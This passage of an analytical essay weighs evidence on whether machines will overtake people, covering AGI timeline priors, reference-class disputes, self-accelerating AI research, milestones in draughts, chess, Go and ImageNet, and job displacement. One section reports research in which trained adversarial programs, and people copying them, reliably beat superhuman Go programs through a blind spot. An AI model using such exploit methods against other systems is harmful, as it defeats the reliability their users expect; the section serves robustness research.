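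The result also depends on what counts as a trial. When trials were calendar years, Davidson's central inputs gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rose to 8% when trials were based on researchers' work and to 15% when they were based on computing power, because both were growing so fast that many of the trials would fall in the next few years. He combined these into a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, after reserving some probability for AGI being impossible. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

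He also considered the objection that the count should start in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that start date lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. But it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as one in the twentieth century. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the chance rose to about 3%.

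Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much lower than 5% would mainly be expressing a belief that, even in 1956, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. A person could defend that belief, but they would need reasons other than the failure so far.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, called the idea of a "first trial" useless because AGI research has no clear first attempt whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of independent trials. He replies that the model assigns probabilities to the different amounts of total effort AGI might need, and that these probabilities can be reasonable even if describing research as trials is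 wrong. In his tests, a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order produced similar probabilities after the first few decades.

The larger limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how capable AI systems are, so his 8% is only a starting point. In 2021 he thought this omission made the model's near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, it could make them too low.

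### If nobody were left to keep the record

All these calculations assume that people would know if machines had already overtaken them. That assumption is safe for general ability and economic replacement, which many people would have witnessed, and for most kinds of lost control. Butler, for example, expected people to live on comfortably under the machines, so they could have written about it.

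The exception is an event that kills everyone. A survey of living Russian-roulette players would find that none had ever lost, however dangerous the game is. Similarly, if overtaking always led to human extinction, anyone alive to check the record would find no case of it, whether the chance per decade had been 1% or 50%. Statisticians call this an observer selection effect. It makes past survival less reassuring, but it is not evidence that machines will overtake people. It also applies only to overtaking that causes extinction, which is a much narrower claim than overtaking alone.

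A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, uses observer selection differently. More people think about when AGI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live in the last doubling period before AGI, so anyone wondering about the date should expect it fairly soon. The argument works only if we can treat ourselves as random draws from everyone who will ever wonder about the date. Researchers in the 1960s, when interest was also growing fast, could have argued the same way and been wrong by at least half a century.

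### Reference class tennis

Psychologists have shown that base rates can give better predictions than detailed plans. In one experiment, people who wrote down where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, just as they said they had done with similar work in the past.

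Yudkowsky recounts these results in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Psychologists use the term "outside view" for judging a case by the record of similar cases and ignoring its details. Yudkowsky objects to how people had begun to use the idea against forecasts about AI. For example, a contributor called taw had grouped the expectation of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and had given such beliefs a success rate of 0%.

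The American historian Henry Adams belongs in that class. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Adams believed that human thought, like technology, accelerated by a fixed law, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. His failed prediction is more relevant than a religious prophet's because he was extrapolating a technological trend. It counts against expecting unlimited acceleration, but not against slower progress past the human level.

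The 0% success rate also depends on where taw drew the boundary of the class. The Industrial Revolution brought about a new world by most people's standards, and if the class includes everyone who foresaw some part of it, the rate is above zero.

The economist Robin Hanson chose a different class, the few past occasions when economic growth jumped to a much faster rate, and predicted another jump. To show how easy it is to choose such a class, Yudkowsky proposed a third, made up of the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. This class suggests that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and declines to take part.

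His test for when to trust a base rate, that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, is a good one. A student's next essay easily passes. Self-improving AI fails for every reference class proposed, because it resembles farming, the origin of life or a religious prophecy less than one student's essay resembles another's.

Hanson replied under the post that he had never tried to end the argument with a single projection. He thinks every forecast relies on abstractions and should be judged by how well grounded those abstractions are. Yudkowsky's forecast uses "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson asked what detail those words leave out and how well other people had done when reasoning with them. The challenge is fair, because someone who rejects all historical analogies has to rely on a theory of how AI will develop, and that theory has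 no track record either.

The term "outside view" makes these disputes harder to follow. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. People now also use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. The experiments on shopping and essays support only the original method. Anyone who says that "the outside view" makes AGI unlikely should name the reference class, list its members and explain why they resemble AGI.

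### Precedents for self-accelerating growth

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), who both expect AGI eventually, make the most careful use of the lack of precedent. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, they estimated the chance that AI and robots would be able to do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less by 2043. This standard for economic replacement is much harder to meet than general ability in an expensive machine. Sanders was working at OpenAI when they wrote the essay.

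Because the whole event has no precedent, they divided it into ten steps and gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns jobs faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in quantity | 60% | 90% |
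| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI does not cause a delay itself | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of these together | 0.4% | 41% |

Some steps have their own base rates. If a severe depression comes about once in 200 years, the chance of one in twenty years is roughly 10%. If half of those would delay AGI, the chance of avoiding that delay is 95%. For other steps, such as inventing the algorithms, the probabilities are only judgments.

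Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities together almost always gives a small number. They cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six hurdles with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles probably has a better than even chance at the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake and point to the 41% for 2100 as a sign that the method can produce a high number.

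Missing precedent comes in when they ask whether early AI might speed up its own development and so bring the date forward. They think this unlikely, mainly because no earlier technology did it:

- Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fed them, but income per person in Britain never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s.
- Electricity made it cheaper to manufacture generating equipment, but its price and output changed gradually over decades.
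- Engineers use computers to design chips, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, with no jump when design software arrived.
- Printed books spread the knowledge needed to write and print more books, and publishing did not explode.

In each of these cases, a technology helped to produce itself but runaway growth didn't follow, so feedback alone isn't enough to cause it. But people did the inventing in all of them. A steam engine gave engineers cheaper coal, but they still had to do the engineering themselves. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) claims that no previous technology could accelerate its own development autonomously, as AI might. If so, the old cases differ from AI in the most important respect and are weak evidence about what happens when machines do the research.

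That doesn't show that AI will take off, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have better arguments than the list of cases. Millions of clever people already exist and few of them work on AI or chips, so they think research is limited more by money than by intelligence. Many skills take slow practice in the real world, which faster thinking can't speed up, and chip factories take years to build. Researchers can check these claims about mechanisms. But the claims apply mainly to AI that is expensive or only about as good as people, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that cheap, superhuman AGI could plausibly accelerate itself.

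There is now some evidence that the feedback has begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an estimate by staff at the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but cautions that this is probably too high. In April 2026 the same model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both figures come from Anthropic's assessments of its own product. They suggest that AI speeds up some AI research, which is consistent with the pattern of steam and chips.

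The dispute is whether the feedback will become strong enough to keep increasing the growth rate. Genewein and colleagues call the result hyperbolic growth, which would in theory reach infinity in a finite time, as Adams imagined. They expect friction and physical limits to slow any real growth into an S-curve long before then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the feedback in all their historical cases "subcritical", a term from nuclear physics, where many subcritical results preceded the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

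### A chain reaction and a power station

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and soon thought of a way to get that power. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. Around the end of 1938, scientists discovered that neutrons split uranium, and within months measurements by physicists in Paris and New York had shown that each split released more than one neutron on average.

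Whether a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself depends on $k$, the average number of neutrons from each split nucleus that go on to split another. Over 1,000 generations, the neutron population shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size if $k$ is 0.99 and grows more than twenty-thousandfold if $k$ is 1.01. In every experiment before December 1942, $k$ had been below 1. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured how the neutrons multiplied as they stacked layers of uranium and graphite, and calculated in advance roughly how many layers they would need. The pile sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, though someone who relied on precedent would have expected it to fail like the earlier experiments. In 1972 French scientists found evidence of an earlier chain reaction, which a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon had sustained about two billion years ago.

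Fusion power had an equally sound theory. Fusion heats the sun, and people set it off in a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Arthur C. Clarke put fusion power on his list of future inventions, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that the world still lacked it in 2020. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. There is still no commercial fusion plant.

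Physicists also had a threshold for fusion, which the engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955, but they underestimated how hard it would be to keep the hot fuel together for long enough. A commercial fusion plant was also a more demanding target than Fermi's pile, which had to work only once, at any price, and produced about enough power to light a torch bulb. The plant has to run for years and sell electricity for less than its competitors, and no theory of the nucleus can show that it will.

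Overtaking people in general ability is like the Chicago experiment in that a single machine would be enough, whatever it cost. Replacing people in the economy is more like commercial fusion, because the machines must also be cheaper than the workers. Just as the sun proves that fusion is possible, the human brain proves that matter can think at the human level, but it doesn't prove that engineers can build something better or something affordable.

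AI lacks a number like $k$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* fits a model of AI research to data, but because it treats the result as uncertain, it also weighs general arguments for and against acceleration. Without a measured quantity and a known threshold, people who argue from theory that machines will overtake humans are closer to Szilard in 1933 than to Fermi in 1942. We can't infer from two examples with known outcomes how often such arguments turn out to be right.

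### What a scientific paper can show

Scientists often publish on future events, even though they can't observe them yet. Astronomers predict the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, and people believe them because the same theory has been right about many past eclipses. Climate scientists project temperatures that no human society has experienced, using physics they have tested on past climates.

Researchers studying whether machines will overtake people could measure what current systems can do and how fast they are improving. They could derive a date or a probability from stated assumptions, as Davidson did, or test one step in an argument by experiment. They could also try to prove that some route is impossible, though such proofs need care. In 1920 the *New York Times* ruled out spaceflight on the grounds that a rocket has nothing to push against in a vacuum, overlooking that it pushes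 against its own exhaust. The newspaper printed a retraction in 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the moon.

Referees can check the data and reasoning in a paper of this kind, but not the outcome. Three academics reviewed Davidson's report, and none of them could have known whether 8% was right. In 1939 a sceptic could have read published measurements of the neutrons released by uranium, but not a paper demonstrating a chain reaction. Researchers can therefore meet Cowen's request for a formal model or calibration in advance, but they could publish a paper showing machines overtaking humanity only after it had happened.

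The most persuasive paper that could be written before AI surpasses human intelligence would make a risky prediction about something that comes sooner. For example, a model of self-accelerating research could predict how much faster AI progress will be in two years and how much of the increase will come from AI's own work. Readers could then compare the prediction with the result. A few successes would give the theory the track record Hanson asked for. If the pace of progress stayed the same while AI did more and more of the research, the case for self-acceleration would be much weaker.

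## The record of machines passing people at single tasks

Machines have outperformed people at many single tasks, and some of these tasks have good records of the scores, opponents and dates. These records are direct evidence only about overtaking people at single tasks. They are evidence about general ability only if success at one task makes success at others more likely.

### Power and arithmetic

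Mechanical power is measured as work done per second. A fit labourer can keep up about 75 watts through a working day, roughly a tenth of a horsepower. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley in England, delivered about 5.5 horsepower, as much as about 55 labourers. It is hard to say that machines first passed people in 1712, though, because Roman water wheels had already ground grain faster than anyone could by hand.

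Machines did not pass people at arithmetic on a single date either, because the best machine was already far faster than people when office machines could still lose to an expert with an abacus. In February 1946 the US Army unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer that could work out the path of an artillery shell in about 30 seconds. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours, or some 2,400 times as long. But that November, an American newspaper in Tokyo held a contest between a Japanese postal clerk with an abacus and a US soldier with an electric calculating machine. The clerk won four of the five rounds and lost only at multiplication.

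### Draughts

Christopher Strachey's draughts program first ran in July 1951, and by 1956 Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that could beat novices. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey. IBM described Nealey as one of the foremost players in the United States, but he had not yet won the Connecticut championship.

The world champion, Marion Tinsley, was a much better test. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with him before he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, and it took the title without winning a game in the match. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), from the research group AI Impacts, uses 1994 as the date when machines reached the top human level. The group warns that its data for draughts come mostly from Wikipedia and are somewhat unreliable.

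The later result is much firmer because it is a proof. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team in Canada, which had built Chinook, proved that either side can force a draw in checkers from the normal starting position, and worked out how. A program that follows their solution cannot lose from that position to any opponent. Nobody has such a proof for the full game of chess or Go.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue played two matches against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, under tournament conditions. In February 1996 it won the first game but lost the match 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reported that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch in New York in May 1997, because he had seemed to get stronger as he learned the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov had claimed that the machine could never surpass human chess ability,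 according to the Centre for Computing History's *IBM's Deep Blue beats Gary Kasparov at chess*.

IBM had roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed, to about 200 million positions a second, and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve its chess knowledge. IBM also organised the match, put up $1.1 million in prize money and paid the officials. Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue outplayed him and he resigned, although analysts soon found that he could have forced a draw. The next three games were drawn. In the sixth, Kasparov made a well-known opening blunder on his seventh move and lost in less than an hour, and Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

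Schaeffer and his co-author Aske Plaat denied that beating Kasparov made Deep Blue the better player. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances, and they pointed out that the machine had not faced other top grandmasters, whose styles might have troubled it. Six games are also a small sample. If two players are exactly equal and half their games are draws, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match.

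Kasparov challenged IBM to ten more games under an independent organiser. IBM declined and retired the machine, which, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, never competed again. So the most famous case of a machine beating a person is fairly weak evidence that the machine was stronger. Later matches gave stronger evidence. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. In June 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½.

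### Teams of people and computers

After his defeat, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), the aim was to show that a human guiding a computer was stronger than either alone.

The best evidence for this came from "freestyle" tournaments, which allowed any help at all. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score on average

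$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game. That is 50% for equal players and 91% for a lead of 400 points. The winners of the first big freestyle tournament, in 2005, were two amateurs from New Hampshire rated only 1685 and 1398. As ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported, they used three ordinary computers and four chess programs. They beat teams that included grandmasters with computers of their own, and finished ahead of the Hydra machines in the same month that Hydra crushed Adams.

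Seven more tournaments followed in the same series, which ended in April 2008 after paying out $132,000 in prizes, according to a forum history by a freestyle player with the screen name Ozymandias (2019). A statistical study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, later compared 850 performances by teams in these events with 849 by computers alone from the same years. It judged the moves with a newer chess program, Stockfish 4, though the program spent less time on each move than the players had. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than computers alone when ranked by the average size of their errors.

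This period has no clear end date. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a freestyle tournament that year still attracted 30 entrants for 29 rounds. In each round, entrants could pick the moves themselves or leave them to a program. But programs kept improving while people did not. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best program's rating in July 2020 as 3558, against a human record of 2882. If the two scales match, the best human player in history would score about 2% against that program. A person who overrules such a program will usually be wrong. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, most top games now end in draws, so people have little chance to show that they contribute anything.

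Chess therefore had a temporary period, lasting at least several years and perhaps more than fifteen, in which machines played better than people, but people working with machines played better than either alone. Anyone who expects such partnerships to last in other fields needs a reason to think those fields differ from chess.

### AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. Deep Blue's method of searching enormous numbers of positions works badly in Go, because a typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is hard to write a formula for who is ahead. In 2015 many researchers thought a program that could beat a top professional was about ten years away.

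Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one at Go in Seoul in March 2016. Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games which moves looked promising, and then improved by playing against itself.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules and learned entirely by playing itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training, whereas the version that played Lee had trained for several months. It found the standard corner openings that human players learn as beginners, and later chose its own variations over them. DeepMind then used nearly the same method for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and beat the strongest programs at both. This matters more for general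 ability than the result in Seoul because the method worked for several games, whereas Deep Blue was built only for chess. DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game.

Like Deep Blue's match, and for the same reason, the match in Seoul doesn't fix the date when programs became better than everyone. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, chose 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and in October AlphaGo Zero beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasoned that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half of its games against him. This inference assumes, wrongly as it later turned out, that strength at Go lies on one scale, so a program that beats a strong program must also beat anyone the strong program would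 beat.

### Image classification

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known contest, a program made five guesses from 1,000 categories for each photograph and scored a point if one of them was right. Few people practise this task, so there was no human champion to compare programs with. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five AI Impacts staff and friends tried the task with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. For a trained human level, AI Impacts used the better of two people who had studied the categories for an earlier paper. That person made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 photographs.

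The best program of 2010 got 28.2% of photographs wrong, more than any of the five volunteers. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, cut the error rate to 15.3% and passed the median volunteer. In 2015 a Microsoft network reached 4.5% and passed the trained person.

The evidence for the second crossing is weak. The human figure is based on only 1,500 photographs, so its standard error is nearly 0.6 percentage points, about as large as the gap between the person and the program. It also comes from just one person. Many of the categories are dog breeds, so the comparison partly tests whether someone has memorised the names. A program that scores higher doesn't necessarily see better than people do.

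### How long the crossings took

AI Impacts collected these dates because of an argument by Yudkowsky. He held that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so AI should pass through the human range very quickly. If so, machines should have gone quickly from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans at single tasks.

| Task | Start and end chosen | Years | Range with other defensible choices |
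|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Between 1956 and 1961, to 1994 | 33–38 | Up to 51, ending with the proof of 2007 |
| Chess | 1957 to 2006 | 49 | About 40 to 56 |
| Go | Before 1987, to 2017 | More than 30 | About 25 to 49 |
| ImageNet | 2012 to 2015 | 3 | About 1 to 4 |

The period for chess starts in 1957, with a program that played at about 800, a beginner's rating. That number comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for which AI Impacts found no source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 by about 1950, which would make the period seven years longer. AI Impacts ended the period in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed Kasparov's rating of 2851. It did not use 1997, because winning one match that year did not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. Ending the period in 1997 would make it 40 years long.

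Early Go programs did not play in human tournaments, so Grace relied on informed guesses by a programmer and a Go website that programs had passed beginners by 1987. They may have reached that level earlier. If the first Go program, from 1968, already played like a beginner, crossing the range of human skill took 49 years. An older AI Impacts page, *The range of human intelligence*, gives about 25 years for most of the range.

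The crossing time for ImageNet changes proportionally more with the choice of starting level. If the starting level is the best volunteer's 89% instead of the median of 81%, AlexNet had not reached it in 2012, and the crossing took about one year. But none of these choices changes a crossing time from three years to thirty, so the difference between the board games and ImageNet is probably real. This is partly because untrained adults are already good at recognising objects, while beginners are bad at chess, so the human range on ImageNet starts much closer to the top.

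These durations are evidence against the idea that machines always pass quickly through the human range. They are weaker evidence about the future, because nearly all the long ones come from board games, and AI Impacts says that general intelligence may behave differently. They also measure the progress of a whole field, including decades when computers were much less powerful, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a single system, crossed the entire range in days. In the forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, the person who asked the question excludes such runs because the first programs to reach a low human level had appeared decades before, but concedes that they may be better evidence of how fast a powerful new system would improve. Both measurements are correct, but the slow one is more suitable for a forecast if researchers must still discover the methods, and the fast one if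 they already have them.

### The blind spot in Go programs

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it normally plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs beat it easily.

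The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before. Searching more positions helps KataGo only a little. When it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

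People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have used the trick against at least four more Go programs.

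In December 2022, KataGo's developer began repairs by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he explained that the program first learned to recognize the danger a few moves before the capture, and that an opponent who set the trap earlier could probably still succeed. In the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one suggested cause is that the network has learned a shortcut for counting the empty points around a group of stones. The shortcut is right more than 99.9% of the time but fails on rings, which rarely come up when the program plays itself.

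Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- **Practice on ring positions.** KataGo's May 2024 network had been through this training, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 56% of games even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against KataGo. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move.
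- **A different type of network.** They trained a strong Go program on a transformer and found that it had the same weakness.

The repairs made attacks harder and more resource-intensive, so enough effort may fix the weakness. But nobody had fixed it by then, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the exploits among such programs' imperfections.

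Machines win nearly every game of Go against people who play normally, but some people can still reliably beat them by playing in unusual ways. Whether machines have overtaken people at Go therefore depends on whether "overtaken" means usually winning or being reliably beaten by no one. Draughts doesn't need this distinction, because a 2007 proof showed how a program can always avoid losing. For almost every other task, claims that machines are "superhuman" rest on average results, which can hide mistakes that a novice would avoid.

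### From many tasks to general ability

The simplest argument from this record is that the list of tasks keeps growing, and if this continues, machines will eventually exceed people at every task we could list. Machines passed people at arithmetic, then at draughts, chess and Go, and people have not permanently regained the lead at any task. In 1960 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do (TIME, 2024). Computers had only recently begun to prove theorems and play beginner's chess. Simon was badly wrong about the date, partly because early successes at a few tasks gave him little idea how hard the others would be.

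The argument is stronger now because one system covers many tasks. The industrial machines Kelly cited each beat people at only a few things, whereas a single language model can write programs, translate and answer medical questions, though not equally well. One Useful Thing reports that in one comparison from the GPT-4 era, an AI beat primary care doctors on 28 of 32 measures and tied on the rest. But it also reports that GPT-4 could give a good diagnosis and then get the simple arithmetic of a prescription wrong.

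The main weakness of the argument is how researchers chose the tasks. They picked chess and Go because the rules are exact, the result is clear within hours, and a program can play millions of practice games at no risk. Most work lacks some or all of these features. Nobody can repeat a merger or raise the same child a million times to learn what works. A list of tasks chosen because they are easy to score will make machines look closer to general ability than they are.

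The gain from passing people at one task is also limited. A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker gives a model in which a right answer is worth $R$ and a wrong one is worth $W$. If people make errors at a rate $h$ and the machine at a rate $e$, replacing people with the machine gains $(h-e)(R-W)$ per decision, which is at most $h(R-W)$. For a task at which people are right 95% of the time, even a perfect machine improves only the remaining 5% of decisions. The value therefore rises once, after the machine passes people, and then levels off. According to the post, better performance at one task might make others easier. A series of single successes could add up to something larger in this way, but the model doesn't show that this happens.

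A random sample of tasks would give better evidence than tasks chosen for convenience. Researchers could draw a few hundred from a full catalogue of the mental tasks people do, including slow ones that are hard to grade, and test a single system on all of them. The case for general ability would be much stronger if the system beat skilled adults at most of these tasks, and much weaker if systems kept failing at the same kinds of tasks for years while scores on games and examinations kept rising.

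### Changing what counts as intelligence

People tend to redefine intelligence after a machine masters a task, as they did in Mitchell's example of chess after Deep Blue. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Schaeffer and Plaat admired Deep Blue, but still wrote in 1997 that its makers had used technology "to create the illusion of intelligence", and compared them with the magician Harry Houdini.

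Some of these revisions are justified. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be too bored with chess to play. His prediction was clear, and it failed when programs that could only play chess beat everyone. It was therefore reasonable to conclude that chess requires less general intelligence than he had thought.

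Someone who expected machines to overtake people could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion. It makes chess weaker evidence of general ability for both sides, but machines have still surpassed people at chess. A sceptic who revises the definition of intelligence each time a machine succeeds should be able to name a task that would count if a machine did it next year. Otherwise, the definition may be one that no machine could ever meet. Maudlin says no output could ever count, so for him the record of tasks is irrelevant, however long it gets.

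## Displaced workers and displaced horses

When a machine can do a task better or more cheaply than people, employers may stop paying people to do it. How those workers fare afterwards is evidence about whether machines can replace people economically, but not about whether machines match their general ability. People who expect AI to replace workers often cite horses, which lost nearly all their work to engines. Skeptics point out that total employment kept growing even as machines eliminated many occupations.

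### Four occupations

In the late 1700s, spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap, and demand for handloom weavers rose sharply. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s. Power looms in factories then took over the work, and fewer than 50,000 of these weavers were left by 1850. Many had kept weaving for less and less money. A weaver who earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 might have earned six in the 1830s, while prices fell by far less.

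Total textile employment still grew for decades, and *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) cites work by the economist James Bessen to explain why. Power looms cut the labour in each yard of cloth, but cloth became much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the industry needed more workers. Employment fell only after customers had about as much cloth as they wanted.

Wages across Britain at first rose much more slowly than output. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. By Allen's figures, a person could have worked from 1790 to 1840 and seen little benefit from the growth in output, though some other historians' figures show wages rising earlier.

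Telephone operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network so that callers could dial their own calls. Cities changed over in different years, so the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), could compare cities that had just lost these jobs with cities that still had them.

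Most of the operators' jobs in a city disappeared when it changed over. Young women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to have a job as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring more of them. But ten years later, the women who had been operators at the time were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working.

Before the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. About 200 women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated artillery tables for the US Army during the Second World War, and six of them became ENIAC's first programmers. NASA still employed human computers in the early 1960s, but the occupation had disappeared by about 1970. No good employment series exists for these workers, so it is hard to say how many found comparable work. Total US employment rose from about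 59 million in 1950 to 79 million in 1970, so a skilled mental occupation can disappear without visibly affecting total employment.

Cash machines took over one of bank tellers' main tasks, handing out money, but for decades the number of tellers did not fall. Bessen reported in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that the average branch in an American city had 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities, helped by looser rules on where they could operate. Together, these figures imply only about 7% fewer tellers in those cities. After about 2010, customers began to bank on their phones, banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell by roughly a third in little more than a decade.

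These cases show that machines can destroy a job without reducing overall employment, but that the people who hold the job at the time can lose badly, even if the next generation doesn't. However, each of these machines did only a small part of what people can do. The switch that replaced telephone operators could not type letters or wait tables, so younger women could still take those jobs. The cases are much less reassuring about a machine that could also do the new jobs.

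### Why steam engines didn't replace horses

American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 25.2 million in 1920, according to USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table of farm census results. The human population also rose about sixfold, from 17 million to 106 million, so there was roughly one farm horse or mule for every four Americans at both dates. Eighty years of steam power had made little difference to that ratio.

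Steam engines increased the need for horses mainly because they were powerful but hard to move. Railways put horses out of work on the routes they served. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and three years after the railway opened there was one. But trains also brought far more passengers and freight to the stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The Wilson Quarterly's *Animal Power* (2009), a review of Ann Norton Greene's history *Horses at Work*, describes her core argument as being that steam engines needed millions of horses to supply the power they could not. One traffic study described by American Heritage counted 7,811 horse-drawn vehicles passing one corner of Broadway in New York.

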